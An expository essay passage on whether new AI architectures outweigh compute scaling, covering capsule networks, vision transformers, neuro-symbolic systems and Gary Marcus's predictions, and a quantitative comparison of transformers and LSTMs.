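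Routing also takes a lot of computation. For a layer of n capsules with d numbers each, Mitterreiter and colleagues put this at about n²d² operations, compared with n²d + nd² for the attention used in transformers. With 1,000 capsules of 16 numbers, that is about 256 million operations against 16 million. *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) had already argued that the computation required for routing kept capsules from being used on ImageNet, and *DeepCaps* (2019) proposed a new routing method because the original connects every capsule in one layer to every capsule in the next.

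By 2023, the best capsule network on ImageNet had reached 60% accuracy, about the same as AlexNet in 2012. The best convolutional networks and transformers had both reached about 90%.

### The hardware explanation

Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who worked on capsules at Google, thought that software and chips deserved much of the blame. *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) explains that GPUs and similar chips are fast because engineers have carefully tuned a small number of routines for them, such as matrix multiplication and standard convolution. Capsules need operations that do not fit these routines. Some tools could generate new routines automatically, but in one trial with an ordinary convolution, the generated routine was still eight times slower than the tuned one after an hour of searching. The best workaround for capsules was to rearrange the data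 to suit existing routines, which meant copying about 100 times as much data as necessary.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, and used capsules as one example. Her strongest historical example is deep learning. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to them, and the field neglected them until GPUs became available. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

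Hooker warns that specialised AI chips make it harder for unusual ideas to compete. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. She acknowledges that it is difficult to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

Slow software can explain why few people trained large capsule networks, and it may have delayed the many small improvements that Sabour and colleagues expected to need. It cannot explain why a plain convolutional network beat capsules on distorted digits, because those networks were small enough to train on existing chips. Faster chips would not fix the problem of dead capsules either. Some of the extra computing time would also remain on any machine, because routing needs more operations.

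The flaws in the design are therefore the better explanation, with hardware as a secondary cause. Slow experiments made those flaws harder to fix. But chipmakers had little reason to build for capsules given their small-scale results, whereas convolutional networks had worked well on small problems long before GPUs made them practical on large ones.

### The vision transformer

While Hinton wanted to build more knowledge of geometry into networks, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google removed most of what convolution had built in. Their 2020 vision transformer cuts an image into patches, commonly 16 × 16 pixels, and processes them much as a language model processes words. It has no built-in rule that neighbouring pixels belong together, so it has to learn how the patches relate.

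Trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the Vision Transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million images the gap largely closed. After training on Google's private collection of 300 million, the largest version reached 88.6% on ImageNet, compared with 87.5% for a leading convolutional network that had used about four times as much compute. The ranking reversed as the training data grew, which is another reason to be cautious about the early capsule results, because built-in assumptions help most when data is scarce.

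In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that convolutional networks matched vision transformers when both had similar compute budgets, so the earlier result does not show that convolution is a handicap at scale. Large-scale training made up for the built-in assumptions that vision transformers lack.

Hinton was right that conventional networks had trouble with unusual viewpoints. ObjectNet, a 2019 test, contains photos of household objects at odd angles and in odd places. In 2021 OpenAI compared a conventional network with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions, whose best version used a vision transformer. Both scored 76% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet the conventional network scored 33% and CLIP 72%. The gain was not due to scale alone, because CLIP had learned from captions as well as from more images. Still, CLIP achieved it without any explicit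 representation of pose, and it used far more data, whereas Hinton had hoped to need less.

### Capsules since 2020

Hinton kept looking for a way to represent parts and wholes. In 2021 he described GLOM, which would do this without routing, but he presented it as an idea, not a working system. Other researchers had more success with a related aim, building symmetries into networks, such as networks that compute the forces between atoms.

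Work on the original design has also continued. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) identifies a quantity that the 2017 routing procedure minimises and proves that the procedure converges. Hinton and colleagues had criticised the 2017 version because they could find no sensible quantity of this kind. The result fills that gap in the theory, but the practical objection remains, since Paik and colleagues found that accuracy usually fell with more rounds of routing.

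## Neuro-symbolic proposals

A neuro-symbolic system joins a neural network, which learns from examples, to a symbolic component, which applies explicit rules to symbols as a logic engine or an ordinary computer program does. The best-known advocate of such hybrids is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. Like Hinton in 2017, Marcus thought that neural networks lacked a structure they needed, but he wanted to add algebra rather than geometry. He has predicted since 2012 that deep learning would fall short without it. He now says that the AI industry has accidentally proved him right, though whether it has depends heavily on what counts as neuro-symbolic.

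### Built-in engines and borrowed tools

The definition of neuro-symbolic AI is "blurry", according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). At a July 2025 seminar, *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, 34 researchers used the term narrowly, to mean deep learning combined with knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, applies it to any language model that can run code.

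For scoring predictions, it is most useful to count a system as neuro-symbolic only if its designers built in a symbolic engine that it needs to do its job. A general model that learns from data may also call a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter when that seems helpful. Here that counts as tool use, because the model still works without those tools, though it does worse on some tasks.

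This definition is fair to Marcus because it covers the main examples of already existing hybrids in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020). AlphaGo could not play at full strength without its tree search. OpenAI's robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube used an existing algorithm to choose the turns and a neural network to control the fingers.

### Marcus's case

The argument starts from a small experiment that Marcus first ran in 1997 and describes in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018). He trained simple neural networks to copy a binary number from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks copied the numbers they had been trained on and some other even ones. Given an odd number such as 1111, they output 1110, and adding layers did not help.

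Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the last input was never switched on during training. Backpropagation adjusts a connection in proportion to the activity of the input that feeds it, so training never changed the connections from that last digit. The network also learned that the last output should always be 0. A person sees the rule "copy whatever is there" after a few examples. A computer program expresses that rule with a variable, f(x) = x, which works for every x, including values never tried before.

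Marcus argued from this that neural networks in general do well on cases that fall between the examples they were trained on and badly on cases beyond them. Much of what people know, such as that liquid escapes from a broken bottle, applies to an unlimited range of cases. He held that operations over variables are the only known way to represent such knowledge reliably. Symbolic systems have those operations but cannot learn well, so he concluded that AI needs both neural networks and symbolic systems.

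Marcus also had a good reply to *The Bitter Lesson*. He pointed out that Sutton's examples, which were games, speech and object recognition, are closed tasks with a fixed range of answers, whereas common sense is open-ended. When he tested GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a story in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, it put the number of frogs at seventeen instead of seven.

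Marcus's Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) also cited a direct contest between hand-written programs and deep learning. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, programs played a dungeon game that generates a new map each time, so they could not memorise the layout. The best hand-written program beat the best deep-learning entry by about three to one. This is good evidence that learning systems of the time were weak at the game. Because the winner contained no neural network, however, the result supports rules directly and hybrids only indirectly. The essay also fairly cited Hinton's 2016 claim that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Six years later, by Marcus's account, it had not replaced a single one.

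Most neuro-symbolic proposals do not claim that a better architecture can replace compute. Marcus predicted that scaling would fail without symbols, but he never wrote that hybrids would need little compute, and he conceded in 2018 that with infinite data and computing power "there might be little need for any other technique". Others have gone further, including d'Avila Garcez (2025), who in *Neurosymbolic AI* offers smaller models and reusable symbolic knowledge as an alternative to ever more compute.

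The argument is weakest where it generalizes from one kind of network to all networks. Marcus acknowledged that convolution already solves a version of the copying problem, for objects that shift position in an image. Another architecture might solve a more general version. A large enough training set could also leave fewer questions outside it.

### Answering questions about pictures

The clearest comparison of hybrids with ordinary networks comes from CLEVR, a 2017 dataset of computer-drawn scenes containing cubes, spheres and cylinders. Its training set has 70,000 images and about 700,000 questions. A typical question, such as "How many cubes are left of the red sphere?", requires several steps.

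Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, divided the work into three parts:

1. One set of neural networks turns the image into a table that lists each object's shape, colour, size, material and position.
2. Another network translates the question into a short program. For the example above, the program would find the red objects, keep the sphere, find everything to its left, keep the cubes and count them.
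3. An ordinary Python program carries out those steps on the table.

Suppose the table lists a red sphere in the middle, a blue cube on the left and a green cube on the right. The third step leaves only the blue cube, so the answer is 1. The symbolic part does the reasoning here, and the networks handle vision and translation.

| System | Accuracy on CLEVR | Help beyond images, questions and answers |
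|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6% | |
| IEP (2017), neural modules arranged by a program | 96.9% | 700,000 programs |
| FiLM (2018), general network | 97.6% | None |
| MAC (2018), general network with attention | 98.9% | None |
| Yi and colleagues' hybrid (2018) | 99.8% | 270 programs and 4,000 labelled scenes |

The hybrid made about a fifth as many errors as the best general network in the table. But it still trained on all the question–answer pairs, and with only 90 sample programs its accuracy fell to 74.4%. General networks had exceeded human accuracy a year earlier. *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors* (2017) reports one that did so without programs and beat the previous best general design by 21 percentage points.

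The hybrids' stronger result was that they needed less training data. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) trained a system without sample programs or labelled attributes. Its executor works with probabilities, so errors in the final answer can be used to correct the vision network. If the system is 90% sure that one object is a cube and 80% sure that another is, it counts 1.7 cubes. When the right answer is 2, training raises both probabilities. They trained the system on 5,000 images, starting with questions about single objects and moving on to harder ones.

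*Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) reports that this system reached 98.9% with a tenth of the training data, beating every rival trained on the same amount by 14 points. That is a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency, though in data rather than compute. Mao told Scientific American that 1% of the data was enough for 92%. However, the system's object detector had trained on another 4,000 images with a box drawn around each object.

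The hybrids also had a less visible advantage on CLEVR. CLEVR generated its questions from programs made of operations such as "filter" and "count", and the hybrids' designers had built in the same sort of operations. Nobody can supply an equivalent set of operations for street photographs or ordinary conversation.

The advantage in accuracy did not last. In 2021 MDETR, a transformer trained to link phrases to objects, reached 99.7% on CLEVR, too close to the ceiling for small differences in score to mean much. The lead changed more than once on CLEVRER, a harder test that uses videos of colliding objects. *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020) describes Aloe, an attention-based network that beat the two leading hybrids on every type of question. It correctly answered 75.6% of questions about what would have happened if an object had been missing,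 compared with 42.2% for the original hybrid. *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language* (2021) describes a hybrid that reconstructed the physics of each scene and regained the overall record. It did especially well when trained on only a fifth of the data.

Aloe relied on some structure, because it received the scene already divided into objects. It did much worse when its designers gave it a plain grid of image features. Structure helped on both tests, but it did not have to take the form of a logic program.

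### CICERO

In November 2022 Meta announced CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Over 40 games in an online league, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

CICERO's planner considers the legal moves, predicts what each player is likely to do given the conversation so far, and repeatedly adjusts its predictions and its own plan. A 2.7-billion-parameter language model then writes messages that fit the plan, and filters discard messages that make no sense or give too much away. Marcus and his colleague Ernest Davis quickly claimed that CICERO vindicated hybrids, stressing how much of its structure people had designed by hand and how much specially prepared data it needed.

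They were right that CICERO is neuro-symbolic under the definition used here, since it cannot choose a move without its planner. The planner is the symbolic part and works by search, but it evaluates positions using neural networks trained through self-play, which makes it close to AlphaGo. Search and learning are the two methods Sutton recommends, so both sides can cite CICERO in support of their view.

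CICERO is harder to claim as a victory over scaling. Meta did not enter a much larger language model without the planner in the same league, so we can't tell whether scale alone would have done as well. Later evidence suggests that planning mattered more than conversation. In 2024, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play about two dozen games against CICERO and found that it won mainly through better tactics and was still poor at deceiving and persuading.

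### Olympiad geometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, is probably the best example of a hybrid that worked. It solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine applies rules such as "angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal" until nothing new follows. Many problems cannot be solved this way because the proof needs a point or line that is not in the original diagram. There are endless possible additions and the engine has no way to choose among them, so a language model suggests one. The engine then works out everything that follows from the larger diagram, and if it still has no proof, the model suggests another addition.

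Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. The model might propose the midpoint of the third side. Joining it to the opposite corner splits the triangle into two smaller ones with matching sides, so the engine can finish the proof.

The engine also produced the training data. It drew random diagrams, deduced what it could, and traced each result back to the facts it depended on. When a proof used a point that the result's statement did not mention, the team treated that point as an example of a useful construction. The process produced about 100 million synthetic proofs, 9 million of which contained an added construction, without using any human proofs.

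On 30 olympiad problems, the symbolic engine solved 14 alone, 18 with hand-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the language model. GPT-4, the leading general model of the time, solved none. The symbolic engine generated data, deduced and verified, while the language model chose which points to add.

Later work suggests that the symbolic part mattered even more. In 2024 Shiven Sinha and colleagues solved 21 of the 30 problems by combining older symbolic methods. In 2025 Boyan Duan and colleagues reported that a program with better rules for adding points, and no neural network, had solved 28. In this narrow subject, a program with built-in knowledge beat one with a learned guide, and it ran on ordinary processors. But plane geometry is unusual because a short list of rules covers most of it.

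### AlphaProof and proofs without an engine

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof attempted the rest of the olympiad using Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small, heavily tested core program accepts a Lean proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

AlphaProof's neural network takes the remaining goals of a proof as input and suggests a step, such as "use induction on n". Lean checks the step and either rejects it or applies it and returns the goals that remain. AlphaProof uses a tree search like AlphaZero's to try sequences of steps until no goals are left. It learned by attempting about 80 million problems, which another language model had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical text, and it received a reward only when Lean accepted a proof.

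At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. They had advantages over the students, because people translated the problems into Lean for them and some solutions took up to three days. Students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

Translating ordinary language into formal logic is the same obstacle that stopped Cyc from learning by reading. Scientific American describes a 2023 test in which GPT-3 tried to translate an English sentence into Cyc's logical language. The output looked right, but it stated that a date was touching a blue object. A symbolic engine's conclusions are only as reliable as its input, and for general use a learned model has to do the translation.

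In 2025, AI models solved olympiad problems without a symbolic engine. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the questions in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the students' time limit, without Lean. Harmonic, whose system is built around Lean, also solved five. Two very different designs therefore reached the same score in the same month, although the comparison was not matched because none of the companies disclosed its compute. An advantage of the models without an engine was that nobody had to translate the problems into a formal language.

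Lean became important for another reason in 2026, when AI systems began to settle famous research problems with proofs that experts would need a long time to check. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described two such proofs in his November 2026 blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of efficient algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with Lean versions.

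In such proofs, the ideas came from the models, and Lean, the symbolic part, verified the results. It may also have shown the models which attempts had failed while they worked. Marcus wanted symbols to carry out the reasoning itself, because he thought networks could not reason reliably. Lean instead makes the networks' reasoning trustworthy by checking it afterward. This is a valuable form of hybrid, though it works best in fields where a computer can check an answer completely.

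### Do code interpreters vindicate Marcus?

In July 2025 Marcus claimed success on broader grounds in his essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, arguing that language models improved once companies let them run Python, a symbolic system. He quoted Chollet as saying that the combination is "obviously" neuro-symbolic under "universally accepted definitions".

Solid evidence shows that tools help. Researchers at Apple asked language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of rings between pegs. With 8 rings, the shortest solution takes 255 moves (2^8 − 1), and the models made mistakes when they had to write out every move. Another group let models write code for such puzzles, and the models did much better. A program for the Tower of Hanoi is only a few lines long and works for any number of rings, which is the benefit Marcus expects from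 variables.

Marcus's 2026 essay *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* examines leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He found a 3,167-line section with 486 branch points and concluded that the agent is better "because it is neurosymbolic" and not because of scaling.

Critics replied that Marcus had changed his criteria. In the online discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter called the argument "a surrender", because by that standard the big AI companies had been proving Marcus right since 2022. A post collected by Backlist, a daily selection from social media, dates tool use to at least 2021, when OpenAI built WebGPT, a language model that could search the web.

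The accusation is partly unfair. Marcus has always asked for a combination of neural and symbolic methods. He described deep learning in 2018 as "one tool among many", and he had been using a broad definition since at least 2020. But if that definition includes AlphaGo and Google Search, then the industry was already doing what he predicted it would have to do when he wrote, and his forecast deserves little credit.

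Comparing scores with and without tools is a better test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions across many subjects, the best model scored 8% when the benchmark appeared in early 2025. That November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with web search and code. Tools therefore added about 8 points, compared with nearly 30 from better models. Part of the gain from tools came from looking up facts, which has little to do with symbolic reasoning.

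The same test works for coding agents if the hand-written program stays fixed and only the model changes. The mini-SWE-agent developers did this with their agent, which is about 100 lines long, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. With GPT-4o, the agent fixed about 22% of them, and with Claude Opus 4.5, released a year later, about 74%. Some of the problems had leaked into training data, so the second figure is probably too high. Still, the program's branch points can't easily explain such a large gap, because the program was the same for both models. Scaling alone doesn't explain it either, because training methods had also improved.

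Marcus sometimes uses the term even more broadly. In the 2025 essay, he suggests that reasoning models borrow from symbolic AI when they try several solutions and combine the results. Under that definition, even the olympiad proofs written in English would count, and it is hard to imagine a successful system that wouldn't.

### Scoring the predictions

The table scores his main predictions with neuro-symbolic in the strict sense.

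| Date | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" | Failed |
| January 2018 | Common-sense reasoning is essentially outside deep learning's scope | Failed |
| February 2020 | Without structured internal models of the world, AI will "forever resemble GPT-2" | Failed, or true in a way that contradicts his other claims |
| February 2020 | "Within a few years" many people will wonder why deep learning did without symbols | Partly right |
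| February 2020 | Any robust system will have a mechanism for binding variables | Undecided, with some support |
| March 2022 | Scaling may be near its limits on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense | Failed on reasoning and common sense |
| March 2022 | Hybrids are the best way forward | Right for some of mathematics and science, wrong for general models |
| July 2024 | Generative AI "will soon flame out" | Failed |

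The predictions about common sense failed most clearly. In 2018, Marcus offered test questions, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and wrote that as far as he knew nobody had even tried to answer such questions with deep learning. By 2023, GPT-4 routinely answered them. The 2022 essay relied partly on results from Gopher, a large DeepMind model that had improved little on common sense as it grew. Gopher scored 70% on WinoGrande, a common-sense test, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% fifteen months later, although with a few worked examples in its prompt.

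The July 2024 forecast comes from *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024). ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users that summer and more than 800 million by October 2025.

The GPT-2 prediction is conditional. Today's models plainly do not resemble GPT-2, but Marcus could reply that they must therefore have acquired internal models of the world. However, they acquired them by training, and he wrote in the same paper that expecting this from larger and larger collections of text was "like waiting for a miracle", so he would have to give up one of the two statements.

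Similarly, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found a mechanism resembling variable binding inside language models in 2023. Given a text in which Alice lives in one country and Bob in another, the model attaches matching tags to each person and their country, and swapping the tags swaps its answers. Marcus had allowed for this in 2020, when he wrote that a neural network whose parts turned out to match symbol manipulation would be a victory for both sides. The finding gives some support to his view of what intelligence requires, but not to his advice on architecture, because nobody designed the tags into the model.

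His prediction about opinion was more accurate. Scientific American reports that papers on neuro-symbolic AI surged from about 2021. It also cites a 2025 survey in which the vast majority of members of a leading AI association doubted that neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence. Developers of the largest models have mostly not acted on that view, except by adding tools.

Marcus defends his 2022 essay more narrowly by saying he meant only the scaling of training data and compute. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), he points out that companies had turned to letting models reason for longer before answering. That is accurate, but longer reasoning also uses more compute. His 2026 post *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* cites disappointing results at Meta and xAI. Those results show that money and chips do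 not guarantee a good model, but the companies that did better also used enormous amounts of both.

He has been most consistently right about reliability. In 2020 he defined his goal as AI that people can count on in unfamiliar situations, and current models still make confident mistakes that a careful person would not. Hybrids have not solved this problem except in domains like geometry and Lean, where all the rules can be written down.

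## The transformer

The transformer is the clearest case of a new architecture that changed what AI could do. Eight researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for machine translation, and within a few years it had replaced the LSTM as the standard design for language models. The researchers reported results showing that it translated better and trained faster than existing systems, but they did not present it as an alternative to scaling. Its advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with the compute budget, which their paper did not predict.

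### Attempts to improve the LSTM

An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Learned switches called gates control what the memory keeps, adds and passes on. The design dates from the mid-1990s, and researchers spent much of the next two decades trying to improve it.

Most changes to the LSTM achieved little. In *LSTM* (2015), Greff, Srivastava and colleagues compared the standard version with eight variants, each different in one respect, on speech, handwriting and music. They tried 200 random settings for every version on each task, which came to 5,400 runs and about 15 years of processor time. No variant was significantly better than the standard LSTM. Removing the forget gate, which lets the memory discard old information, made it worse on all three tasks. In a wider search described in *NAS-Bench-NLP* (2020), Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues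 tried over ten thousand modifications of recurrent networks and found none that consistently beat the LSTM.

Researchers had reported large gains in language modelling from two recurrent designs newer than the LSTM. One, the recurrent highway network, does several rounds of processing on each token. An automated search had picked the other from thousands of candidates. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, gave both designs and the LSTM the same number of parameters and let an automatic tuner choose the settings for each. The table shows their perplexity on Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

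| Design (24–28 million parameters) | Earlier published result | With equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. It also did best on a second dataset, by a wider margin, and on a third the designs performed almost equally well. Melis and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that the highway network's inventors had tuned their own design more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM.

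Making LSTMs bigger worked better than redesigning them. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), an LSTM with 0.8 billion parameters had a perplexity of 54.1 on a large benchmark, and one with much larger recurrent layers and 1.8 billion parameters reached 30.6. The searches for better designs had covered only models that read a text step by step, but a forecaster in early 2017 could reasonably have concluded that architecture hardly mattered for language.

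### How attention avoids working step by step

An LSTM updates its memory with the rule

c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · z(t)

where c is the memory, z is new information, and the gates f and i set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new information to add. The network computes z, f and i from the current token and its own previous output, so it can't start on token 500 until it has finished token 499. A GPU can do thousands of calculations at once, but a single text gives it only one step's work at a time. Engineers can process many texts together, until the GPU runs out of memory.

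Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) let a recurrent translation system refer back to particular words in the source sentence. This raised its BLEU score by up to 5.0 points, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) kept attention and removed the recurrent network.

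For each position in the text, a transformer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with all the keys, turns the resulting scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values for all positions, and d is the length of each key. Softmax converts scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the token "it" scores 2 against "dog" and 0 against both "slept" and "because". Softmax gives "dog" a weight of e² ÷ (e² + 1 + 1), or 79%, and the other two about 11% each. The new representation of "it" therefore comes mostly from "dog".

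Within a layer, a transformer can compute the result for each position without needing the results for the others. During training the whole text is available in advance, so a GPU can process every position at once with a few large matrix multiplications, the operation it does best. A mask stops the model from using later tokens to predict earlier ones. The speed-up applies to training and to reading a prompt, but a transformer still writes one token at a time.

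Each layer of the transformer runs several attention operations in parallel, eight in the basic version, and then passes the result at each position through a small ordinary neural network. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the transformer also adds a signal to each token that marks its position.

Attention links any two positions directly, whereas an LSTM has to carry information through every step between them. Attention also takes less computation for sentences, but more for long documents. For n tokens and representations of d numbers, an attention layer takes about n²d operations and a recurrent layer about nd². With d = 512, a 50-token sentence takes about 1.3 million operations with attention and 13 million with recurrence, while a 5,000-token document takes about 12.8 billion with attention and 1.3 billion with recurrence.

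### What the 2017 paper claimed

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on two standard translation tasks. They estimated the training compute for each system from its training time and the speed of its GPUs.

| System | English–German BLEU | Training operations | English–French BLEU | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
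| ConvS2S, a convolutional system | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S, several models combined | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

On English–German, the big transformer used about as much training compute as Google's recurrent system and scored 3.8 points higher. The base version beat the combined convolutional models with about a twenty-third of their compute. On English–French, the big transformer beat the same combination with about a fiftieth of the compute, although one passage in the paper gives its score as 41.0, which would put it slightly behind. The base version did worse than every rival on English–French, which had eight times as many training sentences as English–German. The big transformer took three and a half days to train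 on one machine with eight GPUs.

The rivals' scores came from other teams' training runs and the compute figures were rough, so this was not a matched comparison. But the differences in compute were so large that tuning alone is unlikely to explain them.

In the paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani and colleagues reported that it produced better translations than earlier models, allowed more parallel computation and took much less time to train. They also showed that it could learn to parse English grammar from only 40,000 sentences, and they planned to try it on images, audio and video. They did not forecast general intelligence or suggest that large budgets would stop mattering. They made an efficiency claim and tested it immediately, and it succeeded. The transformer made scaling more productive, and developers responded by training far larger models.

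### LSTMs and transformers as language models

In their 2020 work on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in stretches of 1,024 tokens, and compared models with the same number of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a stretch as well as the transformers did, but predicted later ones less well.

A likely reason is that an LSTM has to compress all earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can access each one. *M²RNN* (2026) attributes most of the LSTM's weakness in language modelling to this small memory. The memory is hard to enlarge because doubling the number of values in it quadruples the number of weights that connect them.

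Kaplan and colleagues matched the models by size, not compute, so their comparison does not give a compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured one in 2025 and later revised their figures. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text, using 40 tokens per parameter. To choose learning rates (how far each training update changes the parameters), they tried eight values at each of 11 model sizes in short runs and fitted a curve to the best ones.

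They then found the lowest loss each design had reached at each level of compute, subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the results from 10^16 operations upwards. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At the compute budgets of 2017, it needed about 77 times as much, which is higher than earlier estimates of 60 and of 20 to 50.

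Changes made to the transformer after 2017 helped much less. Gundlach and colleagues built an older version by reversing four of them: the activation function, the type and placement of normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range), the way of marking positions, and the learning-rate schedule. The modern version improved on it by a factor of only 1.33. Multiplying the gains from separate tests of each change would have predicted 3.55, so combining the results of ablations this way can be misleading. The exponent also changed little, from 0.089 for the older transformer to 0.093 for the modern one, compared with 0.067 for the LSTM.

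### Why the gain grows with compute

These exponents explain why the gap widens. Suppose the new design needs compute D to match the excess loss that the old one reaches with compute C:

B · D^(−b) = A · C^(−a)

Solving for D gives

D = (B/A)^(1/b) · C^(a/b)

Dividing C by D gives the formula for the gain used earlier:

gain = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

The gain rises with C here because b is larger than a.

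Gundlach and colleagues fitted A = 39.7 and a = 0.067 for the LSTM, and B = 86.2 and b = 0.093 for the modern transformer. With these values, an LSTM trained with 10^18 operations has an excess loss of 39.7 × (10^18)^(−0.067), or about 2.47. The transformer reaches the same loss with about 3.9 × 10^16 operations, a gain of about 26-fold. The table repeats the calculation at other budgets.

| LSTM's training compute | Excess loss | Compute the transformer needs | Gain |
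|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 3.36 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 2.47 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 1.81 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 93 |

The constants are rounded, so these gains differ slightly from the 7.9 and 29 in the study. The transformer's larger coefficient would be a disadvantage on its own, but its steeper slope more than offsets it at all three budgets.

### The 3,360-fold total for 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a 2023 training budget, and estimated that algorithms had become about 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM. The total is the product of three parts, apart from rounding:

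- The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- The change from Kaplan and colleagues' advice to Chinchilla's, under which model size and data grow equally fast, contributed 3.7. Following the older advice cost almost nothing at around 10^18 operations but became more wasteful as budgets grew.
- All the other changes contributed 2.6.

These figures measure how much more compute than the transformer's budget an LSTM would need to match the transformer. They are larger than they would be if measured from the LSTM's budget, because the matching LSTM is much further along its scaling curve. With the published constants, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times the 2023 budget to match a well-balanced early transformer, which is close to the study's 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300.

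Most of the 2.6 comes from a later addition called mixture-of-experts, which replaces each of the transformer's small ordinary networks with a set of parallel networks, called experts. A learned router sends each token to only a few of them. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that the compute such a model uses depends on its active parameters, not its total. A model with 100 billion parameters that activates 10 billion for each token therefore uses roughly as much compute per token as an ordinary 10-billion-parameter model. The idea is older than the transformer, and one of the systems that Vaswani and colleagues beat in 2017 used it. Gundlach and colleagues took their figure for the gain from mixture-of-experts, at most 2, from other studies and did not test the method themselves.

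Mixture-of-experts models also show how much a rate of progress depends on the baseline. If developers train these models on ever larger budgets, their gain over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over an ordinary transformer stays twofold. A rapidly growing advantage over an old design can therefore come entirely from larger budgets.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The 3,360 is much less certain than the 7.9. The largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10^17 operations to train, assuming six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

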